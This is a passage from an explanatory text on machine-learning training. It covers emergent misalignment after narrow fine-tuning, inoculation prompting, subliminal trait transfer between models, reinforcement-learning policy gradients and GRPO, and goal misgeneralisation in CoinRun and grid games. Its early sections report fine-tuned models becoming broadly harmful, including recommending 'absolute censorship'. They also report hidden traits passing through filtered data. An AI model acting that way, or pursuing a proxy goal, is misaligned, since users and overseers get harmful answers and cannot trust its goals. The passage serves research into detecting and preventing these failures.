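or about even. After two, they are about 100 to 1 in favour of the saboteur, who would also give harmful answers to other questions. If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a security class, the helper and the saboteur would both be likely to write it. The flawed answer would then provide almost no evidence about who was speaking, and the odds would stay near 99 to 1 in favour of the helper.

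Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but it can produce a similar result. Making a malicious character more likely in general lowers the loss on flawed code, and if the model can make that change in one place, it may be easier to learn than a separate rule for code. This explanation accounts for the results of both controls, but it doesn't show that the network contains anything like a list of characters.

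The full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* refers to a different account, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. In the simplest version, the model falls back to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Results from Tice and colleagues count against that version. They fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to do extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned with each dataset, including the model trained on text about well-behaved AI, which had rarely chosen the misaligned action even before post-training. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, that model recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. If fine-tuning had only removed the effects of later training, this model should have stayed better behaved than the others, but it did not do so consistently.

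This experiment also replicated the spread of misbehaviour with different data and smaller models, but it had no version with a legitimate stated purpose, so it doesn't test the explanation for the educational control. GPT-4o both generated the harmful advice and judged the answers, counting a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A different judge or threshold would give different rates. The questions were short and open-ended, so the answers are better evidence of what a model writes in conversation than of what it would do as an agent.

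### Inoculation prompting

The educational control suggests a remedy for training data that contain an unwanted habit. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues separately described this remedy, called inoculation prompting, in 2025. A developer requests the habit in the training prompts, for example by adding an instruction to write code with a security flaw, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

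Suppose the model gives a flawed line of code a probability of 1% after an ordinary request and 60% after a request for flaws. The gap between that probability and 1, which drives the update, falls from 0.99 to 0.40, so the example changes the weights less. What the model learns can also depend on the instruction, because it can lower its loss by getting better at writing flawed code on request without becoming more likely to write it unasked.

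Tice and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as one of the best current defences against emergent misalignment, along with steering a model's internal activity during training. They see a parallel between inoculation prompting and their own documents about good behaviour, many of which mention a tempting bad action and explain why the AI rejected it. In both cases, the text includes the unwanted behaviour, but its context limits what a model can learn from it.

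Inoculation can't protect against a flaw that nobody has noticed, because a developer must recognise a habit before writing an instruction that asks for it. The trained model may also still misbehave if a user happens to write something like the training instruction. And if the instruction doesn't change the probability of the bad answer, the update is as large as it would have been without the instruction.

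### Subliminal learning

Training data can pass a trait from one model to another even when nothing in the data refers to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on these lists then named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

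The role of the shared base model has a mathematical explanation if the teacher's preference comes from a small change δ to its weights. Let J describe how the outputs for number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

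δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

This can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless δ has no effect on the numbers. The prompts don't have to concern owls for the calculation to hold, but the student and teacher must start from the same weights, because the same change δ can have quite different effects in a network with other weights.

The result applies to a single small training step, so it can't be used to predict how strong the transferred preference will be after full fine-tuning. It does show why checking the meaning of synthetic data may not be enough. A filter can remove every mention of an animal from a teacher's output, but the remaining numbers still depend on the teacher's weights.

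## Reinforcement learning: how the learner's own actions produce its training data

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its training examples by acting, so every update to its policy also changes its training distribution.

### The probability of a trajectory

Call the starting situation s₁, the first action a₁, the next situation s₂, and so on. A trajectory τ then has the probability

P(τ) = ρ(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × ...

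| Factor | Meaning | What sets it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ(s₁) | How often each task or starting situation comes up | The designer | When the designer changes it |
| π(a \| s) | The policy's probability for each action | The network's weights | After every update |
| p(s′ \| s, a) | How the environment responds to an action | The designer's choice of environment | When the designer changes it |

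In the four-square maze from the first section, an agent can reach the top right by going right and then up, or up and then right. If it picks each first move half the time, half of its trajectories pass through the top-left square. If training raises the probability of going right first to 90%, only 10% of the new trajectories pass through that square, even though the maze hasn't changed.

When a language model answers a question, ρ is the distribution of prompts. The environment only adds each chosen token to the text, so every p equals 1 and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If the model can search the web, the environment also includes whatever the search engine returns.

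### Learning from sampled behaviour

The agent's objective is its expected reward, J = Σ P(τ) R(τ), where R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory. To find how J changes with the weights, use the fact that the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum. The terms for ρ and p don't depend on the weights, so their gradients are zero, and only the policy's terms remain:

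∇J = E[R(τ) × (∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇log π(a₂ | s₂) + ...)], where τ comes from π

This is the policy gradient. The algorithm runs the current policy, records its actions, and makes each recorded action more likely in proportion to the reward R. It doesn't need a formula for the environment. In practice, most algorithms replace R with an advantage A, the reward minus a typical reward for the same task, so that below-average attempts become less likely.

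Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same log-probabilities. For a prompt x and a response y, the two losses are

fine-tuning: −E[log π(y | x)], where y comes from the demonstrations

reinforcement learning: −E[A × log π(y | x)], where y comes from π

A demonstration can contain a solution that the model would never write itself, but reinforcement learning can directly strengthen only solutions that the model produces. If a solution has a probability of one in a million, the model will need about a million attempts on average to produce it. Before then, the solution can still become more likely indirectly, because training on one problem changes weights that the network also uses on others.

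### Eight attempts at one task

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, calculates the advantage by comparing several attempts at the same task. If attempt i receives the reward rᵢ, then

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

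With a success rate of q, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Developers therefore filter tasks by difficulty to avoid using compute on attempts the model can't learn from. *KARL* (2026), which trained a search agent built on GLM-4.5-Air, discarded every training prompt that the starting model solved in all or none of 16 attempts. A model with a 5% success rate on a problem fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time, so this filter would often discard a problem the model could have learned from.

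The set of useful tasks also changes as the model improves. A problem that nearly always produces a signal at a 50% success rate rarely produces one at 99%, while a problem whose success rate climbs from 0.1% to 10% becomes useful. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this shift in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the MATH problems for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem. The share of problems with seven or eight correct attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth epoch, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on held-out problems stayed at about 72%.

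### Copying fixed demonstrations

A simpler way to train an agent is to record an expert and fit a policy to the expert's actions. The training distribution then stays fixed, but it contains only situations the expert reached. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studied what happens when the learner makes a mistake and reaches a situation the expert never encountered.

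Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, and an episode has T steps. In the worst case, one mistake puts the learner in unfamiliar territory, where it errs at every remaining step. An early mistake can therefore cost nearly T steps, and there are T chances to make the first one. Ross and Bagnell had shown earlier that the extra cost is at most

T² × ε

If mistakes had no effect on later situations, it would be only T × ε. The quadratic bound is tight, meaning that mistakes do grow this fast in some problems. In one example, which Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen, the learner predicts a sequence in which each output becomes the input for the next prediction. It trains with the correct previous output but has to use its own at test time. With an error rate of 0.1%, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in a sequence of 100 outputs and 17.7 in a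 sequence of 200. Without compounding, the numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

In many tasks, mistakes are easier to recover from. If an expert who took over after a mistake could recover with at most u in added loss, then a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches has an added loss of at most u × T × ε over T steps. Keeping this bound small requires a low error rate in those situations, but fixed demonstrations don't provide training data for them.

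Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to supply the missing data. The developer first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, then runs it and asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reaches. The developer adds these answers to the dataset and trains a new policy on the whole dataset. The process repeats with each new policy, and the developer keeps the one that does best in validation.

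One test of DAgger used a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off. A human demonstrated the steering. Ordinary imitation didn't improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In Super Mario Bros., ordinary imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and never showed what to do right next to it. Policies trained with DAgger also got stuck early on, but they then received the expert's corrections and learned to get free.

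DAgger helps less when the learner's mistakes have less effect on its later inputs. In a test on handwritten words, the learner's only effect on its next input was the letter it had just predicted. Accuracy was 83.6% with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. DAgger also needs an expert who can give the right action in any situation. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward for the outcome, but the agent has to find the right action by trial and error.

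### Why on-policy training forgets less

Training on a new task can make a model worse at things it could already do. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much models forgot after fine-tuning on example answers with how much they forgot after GRPO. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used the same prompts for both methods, did dozens of runs at different settings, and then compared models that had learned the new task equally well.

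The models trained with GRPO stayed nearly unchanged on older abilities, such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. The fine-tuned models got worse, most of all in the mathematics experiment. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a more recent comparison, found a similar difference on six general benchmarks, where fine-tuning lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points and reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged.

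To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task with many equally good answers. A network sees a handwritten digit and is right if it names any digit of the same parity, so "8" is a correct answer for a picture of a 4. Suppose the starting network answers "4" with probability 60%, "8" with 20% and "9" with 20%. Dropping the wrong answer, "9", and scaling up the others in proportion gives 75% for "4" and 25% for "8", with a KL divergence from the original distribution of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. A network that learns to copy a demonstrator who labels every even digit "8" also gets perfect accuracy on even digits, but its divergence for this picture is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61.

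Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it reweights answers that the network already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, with a pass-or-fail reward, keeping only the successful samples gives the distribution closest to the old one among those that always succeed. Under further conditions, the policy gradient converges to the closest successful policy. One condition, which may not hold for neural networks, is that any blend of two available policies is also available.

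In the digit task, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence on the new task, whichever method had trained the network. The curve explained 96% of the variation (71% in the language models). The size of the weight change explained much less, between 34% and 58% depending on the measure. The theory doesn't fully match the experiments, because KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first and the theorem uses the opposite order from the best predictor. Both orders predicted forgetting well in the digit task, however.

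Two more experiments point to the data and not the algorithm. In the first, fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the second, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Uses only correct answers | Also pushes away from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | Little forgetting | Little forgetting (GRPO) |
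| Answers from elsewhere | More forgetting (fine-tuning) | More forgetting |

The deciding factor was whether the model itself had written the answers. This comparison counts against another team's explanation, which credited the negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a large shift on a new task disrupts old abilities, and they haven't tested the relationship on the largest models.

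### A controlled study of pretraining and reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning mostly reweights what a model already does, it may be unable to teach anything new. This is hard to test with ordinary language models because nobody knows exactly which problems their pretraining text contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) got around this by generating all the data themselves in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*.

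The researchers used arithmetic word problems about zoos, schools or film festivals. A program created a chain of calculations and then put it into words, so the researchers could control both the number of operations and the story. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

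They then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations (8 to 10 according to the appendix), 9 to 12, 11 to 14 or 17 to 20. For all four ranges, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on test problems with 2 to 10 operations but did not raise pass@128. The starting model already solved nearly all of these test problems within 128 attempts.

The results were different on harder problems. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on new problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved. Training on the easiest or hardest range soon stopped increasing the reward, as the mixed-group calculation predicts. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that the model fails on a single attempt but sometimes solves when given many,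 and measuring again as the model improves.

In a second experiment, problems set in a school made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pretraining data. These school problems had only two operations, while the zoo problems in the same data had 2 to 20. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every length. Models pretrained with 0% or 0.1% school problems didn't learn to solve the longer school problems. Models pretrained with 1% learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

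The threshold between 0.1% and 1% depends on what the rare examples contain. In another run, school problems again made up 0.1% of pretraining but had up to 20 operations, like the zoo problems. The model then got much better at school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. The share of school problems in reinforcement learning also matters. When pretraining included 1% simple school problems, a 1% share had little effect, while a 10% share raised pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points.

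Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems that mostly had 11 to 14 operations. Pass@1 on problems of that length was highest when reinforcement learning got a small share of the computation, while pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations was highest when it got a large share. On these longer problems, combining the two methods beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% at one budget, but reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 at larger budgets.

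These results come from very small models and one family of problems, so the percentages won't carry over to a commercial model. The study does show that reinforcement learning can produce solutions to problems that the starting model couldn't solve in 128 attempts, and that whether it does depends on both the pretraining data and the choice of tasks.

### The dispute over new abilities

The study by Zhang and colleagues was partly a response to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved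 about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

The trained model could solve almost no problems that its starting model couldn't. The starting model also gave the trained model's responses a high probability, at least on the two problems tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make a model find its existing solutions more often but don't add new ones. Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

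With so many attempts, the starting model could reach some correct answers by luck. The researchers read the responses to 25 rarely solved school problems and found at least one valid chain of reasoning from the starting model on 24 of them. Making the trained model's output more random didn't restore its ability to solve the problems it had lost.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the starting model rarely solves. If a small group of attempts contains no correct one, training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it samples the right one. Chen and colleagues add that most updates can't improve pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion. Further practice on that problem raises pass@1 but can't extend the set of solvable problems,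 and it may reduce the variety of the model's answers.

Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues found that during training the model began to solve some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but stopped solving a larger number of others. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on such problems requires penalising wrong answers directly, because GRPO compares attempts within a group and gives no signal when they all fail. However, a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem would still fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of the problems counted as new.

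Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, controlled for this kind of luck by subtracting the number of problems that only the starting model solved from the number that only the trained model solved. The study tested 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on physics and mathematics. All had started from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. After the subtraction, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to pass@1 on any test set. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% were confirmed as newly solved.

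Yang found that much of the improvement from training came from finishing answers within a length limit. In one comparison with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and their starting models scored 44%. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. When the starting models already had enough room to finish, the gain from training came mostly from getting the right answer more reliably.

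Smaller experiments on familiar mathematics had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The starting model could also solve all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts at each.

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from a more specialised task, writing formal specifications of what a program should do. *AuXSpec* (2026) tests a 27-billion-parameter model on 300 problems before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 256 attempts at each. The trained version solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and missed only one that the earlier version solved, a difference far too large to be chance. The trained version led at every number of attempts, but its lead shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, so the earlier version might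 solve some of the 33 with many more attempts.

Search agents provide only limited evidence that reinforcement learning enables a model to solve problems it could not solve before. *KARL* reports that its trained agent did better with two attempts than the starting model did with 16, and that it solved prompts excluded because the starting model always failed them. But 16 attempts may be too few for this comparison, since Yue and colleagues found that trained models led at small numbers of attempts and starting models caught up only later. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) allowed 64 attempts. On questions that required comparing facts from several searches, the trained agent solved five problems that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. On mathematics, which was excluded from its training, it gained three problems and lost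 three. Since that many results can change without any overall improvement, the net gain of four on the search questions is only suggestive.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the answer depends on what pretraining covered, which would explain most of these results. Web text covers school and competition mathematics heavily, so a large model can usually find a solution in a few hundred attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable. Web text probably contains far fewer formal program specifications, which leaves more for reinforcement learning to add. Nobody has measured this coverage for the larger models, so the explanation remains a conjecture outside the controlled study.

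The two sides also partly disagree about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle it can solve any problem with enough attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the success rate on a long problem is roughly the product of the success rates of its steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in about 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The model has learned no new step, but it can now regularly solve a problem that it would usually have failed even with 256 attempts.

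The same multiplication makes long problems hard to learn from a reward for the final answer alone, because the first success may take thousands of attempts. One remedy is to reward correct steps. According to the theory in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), checking a response as the model writes it can keep training from becoming exponentially harder as responses get longer. When Zhang and colleagues added such a reward, pass@1 on their longer problems rose by 4 to 5%.

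Another remedy is to bring in solutions from outside the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised pass@256 for models from three families. This result is compatible with the view of Yue and colleagues, since the new solutions came from the teacher and reinforcement learning made the model use them more often.

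## How the range of training levels decides which goal an agent learns

An agent's performance on unseen game levels depends largely on how many levels it trained on. The goal it pursues in those unseen levels depends more on which features varied across the training levels.

### Success on unseen levels

Researchers used to train and test most game-playing agents on the same levels, so a high score could mean that an agent had memorised them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they haven't trained on. A character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles and monsters to collect a single coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on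 others from the same distribution.

They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a new level in every episode, about 2 million in all. Every agent got the same amount of practice, 256 million steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small convolutional network and by a larger one called IMPALA:

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
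|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Both networks, when trained on 100 levels, solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new levels. The larger network needed far fewer training levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones it trained on, so the number required depends on the architecture as well as the game. In randomly generated mazes, the gap between performance on training mazes and new ones was still 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and disappeared only at about 128,000.

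*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of the Procgen collection. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the training score, whereas in image classification a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The researchers attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels in a large set, because skills learned on the easy levels help with the hard ones.

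In another experiment, the agents always met the levels in the same order and went back to the first level whenever they failed. They became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The agents had kept repeating the same few levels after failing, so their training data had little variety even though the supply of levels was unlimited.

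A common test now is to train an agent on 200 levels of a game in easy mode, or 500 in hard mode, then test it on the full distribution of levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) uses this test and reports that leading algorithms of the time still did significantly worse on new levels than on the training levels in every Procgen game.

In all these experiments, the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. A larger training set represents the generator's output better, but it still includes only levels that the generator can produce.

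### Randomised simulators

The gap between training and use is wider in robotics. Practice on a real robot is slow, so designers often train in a simulator, whose images and physics differ from the real ones. To help with this, domain randomisation varies the simulator's properties at random during training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, hoped that the network would then handle real images as one more variation. They trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter.

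*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes the method as an ordinary average loss. Let x be a relevant property, such as a block's position, and e an irrelevant one, such as its colour. The simulator produces a picture o(x, e) with the right answer y, and training minimises

E over e, E over x of loss(o(x, e), y)

where the simulator draws e independently of x. If blocks on the left of the table were always red, a network could locate a block by its colour. Drawing the colour independently makes it useless as a cue, so the loss favours a network that ignores it. The argument requires that the right answer really doesn't depend on e.

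Friction and weight don't always meet that requirement, since a slippery block may need a firmer grip. A policy with some memory can then do better, because it can infer the friction from what just happened. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the use of recurrent networks, which have this kind of memory. It also explains that engineers first calibrate the simulator against the physical robot, so that random variation around the calibrated values is likely to include the real ones.

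Randomisation removes only the cues that the designer thinks to vary. CoinRun's generator varies the terrain, obstacles and monsters, but puts the coin at the right end of every level.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, it still avoided obstacles and monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

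This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the intended goal was underspecified, and another 100,000 levels from the same generator wouldn't have separated the two.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels on which the coin was placed at random. They counted failures where the agent died or got stuck separately from those where it reached the end of the level without the coin. Moving the coin on 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to finish without it, and moving it on more levels reduced these failures further. As in the ship experiment, 2% was enough because the other 98% of the examples fitted both goals.

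An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the success rate is misleading. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the moved coin on 59.1% of 50,000 levels. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right got it on 55.5%. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and holes.

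Shah, Varma and colleagues also repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's reward. They then trained agents with a wider range of coin positions. When the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The training levels therefore don't have to include every coin position, because it can be enough that running to the end often fails.

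Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, tried to solve the problem without rewards from the new levels. Their agent recorded what it saw on 50 levels with moved coins, and a proprietary algorithm used these images to produce two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. A person chose between them, and the agent trained further on the new levels using the chosen function. It then got the coin on 71.7% of levels. The researchers call the problem solved, but their method depends on unlabelled data from the test distribution, and the published evidence covers only this game.

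### Two conditions for a proxy goal

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold before an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal:

1. The training environment varies enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere.
2. Some proxy goal earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training, but not in the new environment.

If the first condition fails, the agent memorises sequences of actions and plays badly on new levels. Adding levels from the same generator can therefore turn an agent that fails harmlessly into one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. When both conditions hold, the agent may still learn the intended goal, depending on its inductive bias. The researchers expect agents to favour proxies that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

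Their other experiments show several such proxies. In one maze game, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on the location until that region was quite large. This seems compatible with the 2% result in CoinRun, because those coins could be anywhere in the level. If the cheese is always near the corner, going there first adds only a few steps.

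In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the agent could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Seeking lines had earned no more reward in training than seeking yellow objects, so even if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, it could not have learned that from the training levels.

An agent can learn to pursue a proxy that doesn't match the reward perfectly. In a game called Keys and Chests, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys may have been easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often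 than it earned a reward.

### Monsters, shields and the length of an episode

Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure by changing only how long each episode lasted. Their agent moved around a grid that started with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It received +1 for collecting an apple and −1 for being caught by a monster. If the agent had a shield when a monster caught it, the monster and the shield disappeared. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

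The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters nearly always remain during the first 25 steps, but later in an episode a trained agent has often destroyed them all. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

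The short episodes contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The agents sometimes ate apples and were rewarded for it, but they were never rewarded for picking up a shield. A person could have worked out from this that shields are useless without monsters. But the training algorithm only adjusts the policy in the situations that come up, and in nearly all of them a shield was the right choice. An agent that always prefers shields therefore earns almost as much reward in 25 steps as one that prefers them only when there are monsters. The preference for shields persisted only partly, since these agents still collected some apples in the later steps.

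In this experiment, the agent's success caused the distribution shift by removing the monsters. Success also caused a shift in a second grid, where an agent earned a reward for each tree it cut down. The agent kept learning in the same environment without a reset, so there was no separate test. New trees grew more slowly when few were left. Under the published formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none.

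While the agent was bad at cutting trees, cutting faster always increased its reward, so its experience fit both "cut trees sustainably" and "cut trees as fast as possible". Once it became good at cutting, it cleared the whole grid in most copies of the environment and got almost no reward for a long time. It eventually learned to leave trees standing when there were few. In a version where no tree could grow on an empty grid, the agent never recovered.

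### Training on the levels with the highest regret

The remedies so far require a designer to know which levels to add. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find them automatically. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the gap between the best possible expected reward on that level and the reward that the policy gets:

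regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Suppose that a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and that the cheese is in the corner on 99% of the levels:

| Policy | Reward when cheese is in the corner | Reward when cheese is elsewhere | Average reward | Highest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

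Ordinary training maximises the average reward. The corner policy loses only 0.01 of it, and real training runs often fall short of the best possible score by more than that. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the policy's highest regret on any level. A second algorithm, the adversary, keeps choosing levels on which the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks levels with the cheese away from the corner.

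Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about each method. The one for ordinary training assumes that training gets within some tolerance of the best score, and that the share of training levels on which the proxy fails is no larger than that tolerance. Under these conditions, at least one policy that pursues the proxy everywhere counts as good enough. With a tolerance of 0.02, the corner policy counts as good enough if the cheese is away from the corner on at most 2% of training levels. If the cheese is away from the corner on 90% of levels after training, a mouse following that policy loses 90% of the possible reward. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, because it makes no assumption about inductive bias.

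For minimax regret, they prove that a policy within the tolerance also comes within the tolerance of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play each one perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that has a regret of at most 0.02 on the most damaging mixture of levels, and therefore on whatever mixture it meets in use.

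Worst-group training on the Waterbirds pictures used a similar idea, but it needed someone to label the groups beforehand, and it compared groups by their loss. An adversary that looked for the lowest reward here would keep choosing mazes where the cheese is walled in, because every policy gets 0 on them, and the mouse would learn nothing. An adversary that looks for high regret has no reason to choose these mazes, because their regret is zero.

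The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the levels on which the proxy fails and the reward on those levels is correct. A designer who never thought about levels where the cheese has moved may not have checked what the reward function does on them.

To test the idea, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid games and varied the share of training levels on which the proxy fails, from 0 to 10%, with 100% for comparison. They compared domain randomisation, which samples levels from the fixed mixture, with two methods that favour levels with high regret. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to the stored levels.

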